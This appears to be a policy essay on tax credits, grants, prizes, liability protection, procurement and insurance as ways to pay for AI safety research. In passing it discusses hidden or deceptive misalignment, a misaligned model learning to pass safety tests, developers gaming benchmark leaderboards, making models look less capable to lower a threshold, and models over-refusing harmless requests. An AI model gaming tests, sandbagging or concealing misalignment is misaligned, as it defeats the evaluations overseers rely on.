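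Payments can also draw companies into a dangerous business. Imagine ten companies that each cause $5 million of harm a year. The government pays them to install a safeguard that cuts the harm to $4 million each, which prevents $10 million in total. If the payment also attracts three more companies, they add $12 million of harm even with the safeguard, and the public is worse off. A fine, by contrast, makes the business less attractive.

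### Clear duties and vague ones

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci argue in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* that threats are better than rewards in simple settings. If everyone can comply at about the same cost and the lawmaker knows that cost, the lawmaker can set the fine high enough that everyone obeys. The fine then never has to be collected, and nobody ends up unfairly poorer.

They see two situations in which payments can be better. In the first, the lawmaker doesn't know what to ask of each person. A law ordering citizens to compose good songs would mostly punish people who can't. Patents and copyright instead reward the few who succeed. An order to discover a way to detect hidden misalignment would also mostly punish people who can't do it.

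In the second, the lawmaker needs much more from some people than from others, as when it wants a few families to give up land for a highway. A threat would make those families bear the cost of something that benefits everyone. The Endangered Species Act, which De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci discuss, did this to landowners who had woodpeckers on their property. An AI law would do something similar if it ordered the developer with the best interpretability team to do research for the whole industry.

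Often a study needs to be done only once. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest compare such cases to rescuing a drowning person, which takes only one bystander. If a law fined each of five developers for not doing the $10 million study, all five might do it, at a total cost of $50 million. A government that offered to pay for one study could choose the developer able to do it most cheaply.

By this reasoning, a legal requirement suits work that every developer should do on its own models, such as testing them for known dangers, as long as the regulator can describe the test. Payment is better suited to research with results that can't be specified in advance and that everyone can use.

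The legal scholar Brian Galle argues in *The Tragedy of the Carrots* (2012) that penalties are usually better than payments, and that governments favour payments largely for political reasons. Governments fund payments through taxes, which discourage some useful work and investment. A company that expects a payment next year also has a reason to delay work it would otherwise do now.

Arbel sees the political appeal of payments as a point in their favour. American politicians see AI as a race with China and are reluctant to restrict their own companies, which a tax credit doesn't do. He also expects regulators to learn from subsidised research what they could sensibly require later. These arguments are fair if the alternative to a credit is nothing, but less convincing where a mandate could pass, as it did in California, New York and Illinois.

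### What a tax credit buys

A tax credit lowers a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on certain work. The table shows how two credits would affect three studies that each cost $10 million. The first study is the one from the earlier example.

| What the study brings the developer | Net result without a credit | With a 20% credit | With a 60% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | –$6 million | –$4 million | $0 |
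| $9 million | –$1 million | +$1 million | +$5 million |
| $12 million | +$2 million | +$4 million | +$8 million |

The 20% credit changes the developer's decision only on the $9 million study. The $4 million study still loses money, and the developer would have done the $12 million study anyway, so the government spends $2 million on that one and gets no additional research. A low credit therefore mostly encourages research that was already nearly profitable, which tends to be the research closest to the product.

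A 60% credit is just enough to make the first study break even, but it is expensive. If developers would do nine profitable studies anyway for every one like the first, the government pays $60 million for one additional study.

That may still be worth it. Most of the $60 million moves from taxpayers to shareholders, and the loss to society is the damage that the extra taxes do to the economy. At 25 cents per dollar raised, a figure the US budget office long recommended for such calculations, that loss is $15 million. The study makes society $44 million better off, so a gain of $29 million remains. A $6 million grant for that one study would do only $1.5 million of damage, but the government would have to know which study to pay for.

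### The proposal for a 25% credit

In 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a safety tax credit in its *AI Security Tax Incentive*. A company would get a credit of 25% on research in eight areas, from alignment and interpretability to data privacy and "human-AI collaboration". To qualify, it would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public safety framework. The credit would expire after ten years so that Congress would have to review it.

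The group pressed Republicans to put the credit in that year's budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congress left the credit out but restored a general tax break for research done in the United States. That made safety research cheaper, but also capabilities research.

A 25% credit on the $10 million study would pay $2.5 million, well short of the $6 million needed. The version in the group's own explainer, *AI Security Tax Incentives*, is worth even less. Haykel gives the example of a developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research. He treats a quarter of that, $10 million, as tax-free income. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, this saves the developer $2.1 million, about 5% of what it spent. An ordinary 25% credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

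It is also unclear whether the credit would cover all of a company's safety spending or only the increase. If a developer raises its spending from $40 million to $44 million, a credit on the full amount would pay it $11 million, nearly all of it for work it was already doing. A credit on only the increase would pay $1 million.

Paying only for increases is much cheaper, but it weakens the incentive. Suppose a developer spent $40 million last year and plans to spend $50 million this year and $60 million next year. It would earn a credit of $2.5 million each year. If it adds a $10 million study this year and still spends $60 million next year, it earns $5 million this year and nothing next year, because its spending no longer rises. The total credit is the same, so the developer is paid earlier but gets no extra money for the study.

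The general US research credit had a milder form of this flaw in the 1980s, and Congress changed the formula in 1989. In the version that many technology companies use now, the credit is 14% of research spending above half the average of the previous three years. A company that spends an extra dollar on research gets 14 cents of credit at once and loses 7 cents of credit over the next three years.

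A developer that makes a loss owes no income tax, so an ordinary tax credit gives it nothing until it makes a profit. Such credits therefore lose much of the advantage that payments have with poorer companies. Haykel suggests the government could pay these developers in cash or let them sell their credits.

The safety framework condition would now add little for large developers, since California already requires them to publish one. The duty to publish findings matters more because it lets rivals use the research, which is the point of paying for it, and lets outsiders judge it. But it also lowers the developer's return on any study it would otherwise have kept to itself, so the credit has to make up for that loss too.

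### Taking the money back

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose combining payments with penalties. They estimate that developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe. (Anthropic's estimate of 6% would put the ratio for its research compute at about 16 to 1.) Their plan includes a tax credit for safety research, another for customers who buy safe products, and a way to recover tax benefits from developers whose systems turn out to be unsafe. The recovered money would fund public safety research.

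According to the tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed an earlier draft, the research credit would cover alignment research, interpretability, testing against attacks and training staff in secure design. The government would start with broad categories of spending it could verify and refine them as the field matured. Companies whose systems created preventable dangers would pay a tax surcharge, whether or not they had claimed the credit.

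Recovering the money, which tax lawyers call recapture, makes the credit partly a reward for results. A developer that has claimed $50 million has $50 million more to lose from a serious failure, which gives it some reason to do research that works. But a rival that did no safety research and claimed no credit would repay nothing after the same failure. Unless the surcharge made up the difference, the law would treat the more careful company more harshly. Both companies would also have a reason to keep quiet about failures that outsiders hadn't noticed.

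Arbel's example of the customer credit is a 10% discount on certified AI services. This could be a powerful incentive, since a developer that lost its certificate would become more expensive than its certified rivals. It would also apply to foreign developers that sold to American customers. But if those customers spent $50 billion a year on certified services, the discount would cost $5 billion a year, enough for 500 studies at $10 million each. The certificate would also have to cover resistance to "deceptive alignment", a form of hidden misalignment, and nobody can reliably test for that.

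Narotzki warns that the tax authority may lack the expertise to tell real safety work from superficial work, and that companies could move abroad to avoid the penalties. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, also list measurement problems and relocation among the pitfalls of AI taxes. They argue that a tax has to fit a specific harm, which is difficult when the harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

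### Research credits elsewhere

Research tax credits lead companies to do more research. One of the better studies, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023) by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, uses a 2008 change in British law that extended a generous tax break to somewhat larger companies. It compares companies just below the new size limit with companies just above it. Those that qualified did more research and took out more patents, and companies working on similar technology also became more inventive.

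The researchers think the response was large partly because smaller companies are often short of cash. The leading AI developers can raise billions of dollars, so they may respond less.

Arbel and Eyal-Cohen take their model from a more specific subsidy, the US tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. From 1983 it paid half the cost of testing such a drug on people. Congress cut the rate to 25% from 2018, and a 2025 bill would restore it to 50%, according to Congress Docket's summary, *Cameron’s Law* (2025). Even the old rate would have paid only $5 million towards the $10 million AI study.

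Hundreds of orphan drugs have won approval since 1983, but the tax credit isn't the only reason. The same law waived fees and gave the maker of an approved drug seven years without competition for that use (Brennan, *Senate Tax Plan Seeks to Reform, Rather Than Repeal*, 2017). In *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008), the economist Wesley Yin found that the law led to a lasting rise in new drug trials for the more common of the rare diseases, but had a much weaker effect for the rarest, which promised the least revenue.

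This is discouraging for AI safety. The subsidy worked best for diseases with enough patients to make a drug profitable once the government had paid part of the cost. The safety research that most needs a subsidy is closer to research on the rarest diseases, because hardly any customers will pay for the results.

Orphan drugs are also far easier to define than AI safety work. A disease generally counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must accept a drug as an orphan before its maker can claim the credit. The credit covers only human trials, which already produce detailed records, and it stops when the FDA approves the drug. No similar agency would decide in advance what counts for an AI safety credit.

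Even with these controls, lawmakers worried that companies were collecting the subsidy for drugs that hardly needed it. In 2017 the Senate considered limiting the credit for drugs that already had approval for a common disease.

A safety credit would also overlap with the general research credit. In *United Therapeutics Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2023), a United States Tax Court case, a biotechnology company's trials partly qualified for both the general credit and the orphan drug credit. The company chose the orphan drug credit for the costs that qualified for both. If Congress didn't let an AI developer claim both the safety credit and the general credit for the same costs, it would also have to choose, and a 25% safety credit would add only the difference between the two.

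The general credit may soon become more valuable to AI developers. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* describes a dispute over whether the credit should cover computing capacity that a company reserves in someone else's data centre. If the credit does cover it, as OpenAI wants, all of OpenAI's research will become cheaper, and a safety credit will have to be larger to shift the company's priorities.

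### Relabelling

A company can also collect a research subsidy by relabelling ordinary work as research. The best evidence comes from China, where companies that spent a set share of their sales on research (3% for large companies) could qualify for a much lower corporate tax rate.

Zhao Chen and colleagues studied Chinese tax records in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021). Many companies reported just enough research spending to qualify for a tax cut. Their other administrative costs dropped suddenly at the qualifying threshold, which suggests that they had relabelled some of those costs as research. Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling accounted for 24% of reported research spending.

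The other 76% was real, and the researchers concluded that even modest spillovers would justify the programme. They also found that a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit where relabelling is common, partly because a company gains nothing by relabelling more than it needs to reach the threshold. Under an ordinary credit, it gains from every dollar it relabels.

British tax officials have found similar problems, estimating that error and fraud accounted for about a quarter of the research tax relief paid to small and medium-sized companies in 2020–21, but only about 4% of relief under the scheme used mainly by large ones. Large AI developers might likewise make few outright false claims, but they wouldn't need to lie, because so much of their work could honestly go under either heading.

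Arbel accepts that it is hard to tell safety research from capability research, and he and Eyal-Cohen include audits in their plan. The earlier draft, summarized on Arbel's website, would also require companies to keep detailed safety records. But he doubts that developers would cheat much. He argues that they already have every reason to spend on capabilities, so it would be irrational to risk their reputations by diverting a modest safety subsidy to capability work.

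This reply doesn't address relabeling, which a developer can do without diverting any money. It carries on with the research it had already planned and describes more of it as safety. A developer that spends more on capabilities has more work it can relabel.

The sums could be large. If Anthropic's safety research uses about $200 million of compute a quarter, or 6% of its total, as roughly estimated earlier, relabeling another 1% of the total as safety research would add about $33 million to that category. A 25% credit on that amount would pay the company more than $8 million a quarter for no new research.

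### Work that serves safety and capability

Some research improves safety and capability together, and excluding all of it would be a mistake. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, physicists at Stanford, are working on a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. They want to make the outcome of training easier to predict, which could help developers steer a model away from unwanted aims. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves the model's performance.

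If the project succeeds, developers will probably want the faster training whether or not they care about the rest. That weakens the case for paying a developer to do such work, since the developer might do it anyway. The case is stronger for paying a university, which can't earn much from a better optimiser and will publish the result.

A government could limit its credit to a short list of work with little commercial use, such as testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. An auditor can check claims against a short list, but the list would soon be out of date and would leave out basic research. The duty to publish may be a better way to exclude commercial work. A developer will not want to give its rivals a method that makes its models more capable, so it will tend to claim the credit only for findings it is willing to share. This doesn't work if the developer can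 redact the valuable parts and still claim the credit.

Subsidies also free up money for other things. A developer that gets $10 million for safety research it had already planned can spend its own $10 million on capabilities. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023), subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its competitors can do harm in a race.

### Public money in Britain

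A government can instead choose which research to fund and pay for it directly. Britain has done this more than most countries, although it spends less on AI safety than the headlines suggest. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the October Budget contained more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies. *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (EconoTimes, 2026) counts £621 million in individual items, of which £415 million goes to security.

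HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) divides the security money as follows:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems, researching their risks and developing technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Using AI to detect biological threats, and developing medical countermeasures |
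| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to defend against cyberattacks |

Only the first item is mainly about making AI systems safe. It makes up 29% of the security money and 19% of the itemised total. The other three protect the country against attacks, including attacks that use AI. They may well be good value, but they don't make any model safer. The biosecurity lab will also get free use of AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, worth up to £200 million, which is a gift from the developers rather than a payment to them.

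The £120 million is in addition to £240 million that the government promised the institute in its 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute spends its money on its own testing and research as well as on grants, and the Treasury set no figure for grants in its announcement.

### The Alignment Project

The institute's largest known grant programme for alignment is the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million, a substantial sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

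By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and chose 60. Grants averaged about £450,000 and the maximum was £1 million, so no grant could have paid for a $10 million study. By Josh You's estimate of Anthropic's spending, £27 million would cover the company's compute and infrastructure for roughly eight hours, though mathematicians and economists need far less compute than a company training a model.

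Some of the money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, charities and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Developers that pool their money share the cost of research they can all use, which partly solves the copying problem without any law. But the contributions are voluntary, and a developer that gives nothing can still read the results.

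The grants also support a group of economists, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems and what a system should remember or forget. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system it calls Scientist AI, in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

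It is too early to judge the results. The institute announced the grants less than ten months ago, and its descriptions of these projects give plans rather than findings.

The programme's future is uncertain. In February the government promised a second round of grants for the summer. By August, the AI Security Institute had said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers considering a move into alignment need to know whether there will be money in three years, much as the makers of CFC substitutes needed to know whether a ban would come.

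Another of the institute's programmes, the Challenge Fund, tries harder to avoid paying for work that would happen anyway. According to AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the fund asks applicants for research that would not otherwise occur, and offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profit organisations. It normally pays them monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. Applicants can exaggerate how much they need the money, but experts in the field read the proposal before the institute pays anything. A tax official usually sees a claim only after the company has done the work.

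Academics and charities are good candidates for grants to do research that anyone can copy, because they don't need to profit from it. But they usually can't study a developer's unreleased models, and they can't decide what the developer does with their findings. LawZero, for example, is training the part of its system that checks hypotheses to act as little as possible on its own initiative, while developers make much of their money from agents that act on their own. Even if LawZero's design works, the grant gives developers no reason to adopt it, just as public research alone gave power companies little reason to install scrubbers.

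## Prizes, legal protection and public purchasing

Grants and most tax credits pay for research whether or not it succeeds. A government can instead offer a reward that a developer receives only after reaching a stated goal. The government then doesn't have to choose the researchers or check how they spent the money, but it must be able to tell whether a developer has met the goal.

A prize must be larger than a grant because the developer bears the risk of failure. The $10 million study would need a grant of $6 million, but if the developer thinks it has a one-in-four chance of winning a prize, the prize must be at least $24 million. A start-up may also be unable to pay for the work before the prize is awarded.

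### Payments for safety milestones

Rehse, Valet and Walter want the EU to set a series of safety milestones and pay a fixed sum to the first developer whose model reaches each one. Companies and universities could use any method, and those that missed one prize could still compete for the next. AI developers raised billions of dollars partly because they could predict how much more data and computing power would improve a model. The payments should encourage them to look for a similarly predictable path to safety.

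The EU would first choose what to measure. The proposal's example is how often a model gets its facts right when a user asks it to. The EU would also need to measure general usefulness, because a model that produces nothing is the safest.

Factual accuracy is an odd first target for a prize, since customers already pay developers to reduce hallucinations. The prize could easily reward work that developers would have done anyway.

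Next, the EU would organise adversarial testing. One group would try to make the model misbehave, and another would judge whether they had succeeded. If a developer knew a test looked for certain forbidden words, it could train its model to avoid those words without making it any less dangerous. It is harder to prepare for many testers who each try something different. Rehse, Valet and Walter stress that the testers also need good incentives, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

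Finally, the EU would set the sum. Only developers know what the work would cost them, and they have a reason to exaggerate. The proposal deals with this in four steps:

1. Developers register for the competition, and only those that register can win.
2. The EU asks a random selection of them for the smallest reward that would make them try to be first. It also asks what they would pay for some advanced computer chips.
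3. Each of these developers must ideally buy chips at the price named by another developer that gave a similar answer about the reward.
4. The EU uses the answers to decide how large a reward would attract enough competitors.

The chips are meant to discourage developers from overstating how much money they need. Suppose a developer needs €20 million and values the chips at €1 million. If it claims to need €40 million, the EU will match it with a company that has more expensive plans and values the chips at, say, €2 million. The developer then overpays for its chips by €1 million.

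But the developer may still profit from the lie. If the EU surveyed five developers and set the prize at their average answer, the false claim would raise the prize by €4 million, and the developer would gain from lying if it had more than a 25% chance of winning. This method therefore suits a large field of competitors better than the handful of companies that train the most advanced models. Rehse, Valet and Walter acknowledge that developers might also collude to push the reward up, but they think careful design could limit the problem, and they would rather set the reward too high than too low.

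### What the vaccine commitment achieved

Rehse, Valet and Walter cite a vaccine programme as a successful precedent. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to help buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Economists call such a promise an advance market commitment.

Manufacturers had to agree to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, they received a share of the fund based on how much they promised to produce. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the expected need, could earn $225 million on top of the price. GSK and Pfizer each made that commitment in 2010.

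Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, estimate that the vaccines reached more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. They helped design the programme, but they acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived, or at what price, without the commitment.

Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which poor countries received over a similar period without such a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

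The commitment did much less for research. An evaluation for Gavi, the vaccine alliance that supervised the programme, found very little effect on the development of new vaccines, because two suitable ones were already at an advanced stage. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the programme had sped up work on new products, although the programme did encourage companies to put several doses in one vial, which cut costs. According to that evaluation, faster uptake was a success, but demand might have been high anyway. MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that poor countries lacked it because of its price.

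The programme is therefore good evidence that a promised reward can get companies to build factories for something they already know how to make, but hardly any evidence that a reward can get them to invent something. The original idea, from 2004, was to encourage research on diseases such as malaria that had no good vaccine, and the pneumococcal programme didn't test that.

An AI safety prize would also lack a safeguard that Kremer and colleagues recommend for distant inventions. They would have the countries receiving a vaccine pay part of its price, so that donors don't waste money on a product that meets the technical requirements but nobody wants. Customers can't provide this check for research on rare AI catastrophes, because they can't tell whether the research works.

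### When developers can game the measure

Rehse, Valet and Walter suggested measuring usefulness with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They thought it would be difficult to game. Four months later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. The site let some developers test models privately and publish only their best score.

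Testing many versions helps a developer even if they are all equally good. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck, a developer that enters 27 such models has a 75% chance that at least one will pass. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which competes on the site, recommend publishing every score. A prize organiser could also limit the number of attempts.

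Some measures are so poorly designed that a developer could do well without any safety work. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct because that is the share of records that are unsafe. Its score is:

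(2 × 1 × 0.527) ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

This beats five of the 21 real models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If the score gave equal weight to recognising safe records, the program would get 0.5, the same as guessing.

A subtler problem is that many safety scores rise when a model simply becomes more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ranked 26 chat models by general ability, using a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared this ranking with the models' rankings on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

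| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in games | –50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | –67% |

For comparison, students' mathematics scores on the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of about 82%. TruthfulQA scores correlate almost as strongly with scores on the ability tests.

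A more capable model may be safer in some ways, such as by making fewer factual mistakes. But a prize for a high TruthfulQA score would mostly go to whoever trained the next large model, and developers already train larger models without one. A prize for reducing sycophancy would be more useful, since that problem got worse as models became more capable. A low correlation between a test's scores and capability doesn't prove that the test is good, though, since a test that gave random scores would have one too.

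The more recent *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) confirms much of this. It compared 53 models on 56 tests and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on BBQ, a popular test of bias, were more closely correlated with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In a typical BBQ question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym, and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so a developer could win a prize for reducing bias just by improving its model's reasoning.

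Desai and colleagues also found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse harmless ones more often. This supports the proposal to measure usefulness alongside safety. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five safety tests and concludes that their scores depend on the testing procedure and are not fixed properties of a model. Anyone offering a prize would therefore have to set the procedure in advance.

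A government could pay only for safety beyond what a model's general ability predicts. If models of a certain ability usually score 80 on a safety test, a developer would be paid only if its model scored above 80. But developers could then earn more by making their models look less capable on the ability tests, which would lower the score they have to beat. No payment formula will help with hidden misalignment until researchers have a test that a misaligned model can't learn to pass.

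### Protection for following a framework

A government can also reward a developer by limiting its legal liability, which lawyers call a safe harbour. This costs the government nothing directly, but victims may lose compensation. A safe harbour can also reassure careful developers that might otherwise leave the market for fear of being fined by mistake.

Texas offers some protection of this kind. Besides shielding companies that find their own violations, TRAIGA refers to recognised risk frameworks, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. These frameworks describe how a company should identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems.

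Lawyers disagree about how much a company gains by following one. Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State-Level AI Governance* (2025) and Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* list doing so as a protection in its own right. On that reading, a company could ignore a violation and still escape liability because its paperwork was in order. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, doing so protects a company only against violations that the company discovers itself through a risk review.

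The legal protection in TRAIGA, Texas's AI act, is a small reward because the act creates little liability to be protected from. A developer that expects to pay $20,000 in penalties won't spend $1 million on a framework to avoid them. Texas also plans a "sandbox" in which companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months without facing action under the act. In return, companies must report every quarter on performance and risks, and regulators could learn from these reports.

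Protection from private lawsuits would be worth far more. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes that government-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The certifiers would be specialists, so they might update their standards faster than a legislature could.

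The danger is that legal protection continues after the standard behind it is out of date. Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million in damages, and it gets a certificate that requires $5 million of tests and frees it from that liability. Two years later, a new kind of misuse adds $30 million to the expected harm, and a $2 million test would prevent it. The developer would pay for the test if it were still liable, but the certificate makes it immune whether or not it runs the test, so it has no financial reason to. It may even lobby against adding the test to the standard.

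AI standards go out of date quickly. NIST first published its framework for generative AI in July 2024, before autonomous agents were widely used. A legislature could reduce this problem by making certificates expire after a year or by protecting developers from liability only for harms that the standard covers. It could also deny protection to a developer that knew of a danger and ignored it, but that would give developers some reason again not to look for dangers. Certifiers also need oversight, because a developer that can choose between them may choose the most lenient.

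### Government contracts

Governments buy a lot of software and can prefer suppliers that do good safety work. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" for the United States. Developers that showed leadership in safety would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research.

Such a preference could be enough to pay for the $10 million study. Suppose a contract would bring a developer $100 million in profit, and a good safety record raises its chance of winning from 30% to 40%. The record is then worth $10 million, more than the $6 million the developer would lose on the study. The preference costs the taxpayer little if the preferred supplier is about as good and as cheap as the others. But the buyer has to tell good safety work from bad, so all the problems of measurement apply here too. A contract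 also tends to reward making the buyer's own product safer. To get research that helps everyone, the government would have to require the developer to publish it.

An agency buying an AI system may not want safeguards. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude it from defence contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

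The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The government has a serious argument that a supplier shouldn't decide which operations an army may carry out, or be able to change the army's software in the middle of one. But a developer needs some influence over its models to add safeguards after release. Other developers can see that they may lose government business if they insist on restrictions, which weakens any promise by the same government to reward safety. A preference for safe suppliers would be more credible if an agency other than the buyer decided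 who qualified.

### When insurers pay for safety

An insurer can reward safety work by charging careful developers less. Insurers told Trout that they might offer an AI developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of roughly 6–10% of the maximum payout. If a careful developer paid 6% for $300 million of cover and a careless one paid 10%, the careful one would pay $12 million less a year.

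Insurers sometimes pay for safety research themselves. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did. But an insurer faces the same copying problem as a developer. Suppose the $10 million study would reduce claims against the whole AI industry by $15 million. An insurer with a fifth of the market would save only $3 million, so it wouldn't pay for the study, but one that covered the whole industry would.

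For this reason Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. He points to the nuclear industry, where one specialised insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its prices to the findings. His proposed law would require a few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, since it would do little to correct the parent's judgement. Insurers would probably refuse to offer that much cover voluntarily, so he wants the government to threaten to force them into a joint scheme if developers don't set up a mutual.

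Insurance has a better record of reducing harm from rare disasters than from everyday accidents. In studies that Trout cites, insurance reduced harm from disasters such as oil spills, but covering small, frequent pollution did little good and sometimes made companies more careless. However, insurers failed to foresee losses on the scale of the September 11 attacks, and an AI catastrophe could also surprise them.

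An insurer also wants to reduce claims, which it can sometimes do without reducing harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help clients keep damaging information out of court. Courts often judge a company's care by what is normal in its industry, so under a negligence rule, a single insurer might even avoid research that led courts to expect more of its customers. Trout therefore wants strict liability, under which better industry practice would not expose the insurer to more claims.

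### Do voluntary safety programmes work?

Public recognition can also serve as a reward. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for AI safety and a public ranking of developers. He argues that a developer can't consistently fake the achievements needed to top a ranking, but Meta privately tested 27 model versions on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, which gives some reason for doubt.

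Arbel's evidence includes the Voluntary Protection Programs run by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. Workplaces that meet the standards get a flag to fly and a place on the agency's website. He reports that their injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages, and treats this as a benefit of following the standards.

The figure can't show that, because safer workplaces are more likely to join. If half the workplaces in an industry have two injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have six, the average is four. If only the safer half joins, members' injury rate will be 50% below average even if the programme has changed nothing. In fact, OSHA generally requires workplaces seeking its top award to have injury rates no higher than their industry's average before they join. Members also have a reason to leave minor injuries unrecorded, because they could lose their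 place over a bad record.

Joining may still make a workplace safer. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than other drivers, and became 30% safer once the monitoring started. To test whether the workplace programme has a similar effect, researchers could compare members with similar workplaces that applied and narrowly missed the standard. Or, as in the study of California's inspections, they could use random selection, in this case to choose which qualified applicants join a year later than the others.

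## A reward and an order for the same work: testing medicines in children

American law both rewards and orders one kind of safety work, testing adult medicines in children. Both programmes have run for more than 20 years, so they offer far more evidence than any AI law.

A drug company needs approval from the FDA, the US drug regulator, to sell a drug, but studies of adults are usually enough to get it. Doctors may then prescribe the drug to children, which is called off-label use. Companies could therefore earn money from young patients without testing the drug on any. Historically, only about 20% of drugs prescribed for children had been tested and approved for use in children, according to *How young can children reliably and validly self-report*.

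Doctors can't just scale down an adult dose by weight, because a child's body may absorb and break down a drug differently. Side effects can differ too. Regulators warned doctors not to give the antidepressant paroxetine to children after its off-label use was linked to suicidal thoughts and hostility.

The Institute of Medicine's *Safe and Effective Medicines for Children* (2012) gives several reasons why companies did so few studies in children. Children are a small market, and few are available for any one trial. Researchers must adapt their methods to different ages and follow stricter ethical rules. Once a drug is on sale, parents have little reason to enter their child in a trial where the child may get a placebo. The private return was so low that even the first trial to show that fluoxetine (Prozac) helps depressed children relied on a public grant (Vitiello, *Recent developments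 and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*, 2008).

### From labelling rules to a reward

In 1994 the FDA told drug companies to look through existing data for information about children that they could add to their labels. The agency didn't ask for new studies, and a company without data could state on the label that the drug's safety in children had not been established.

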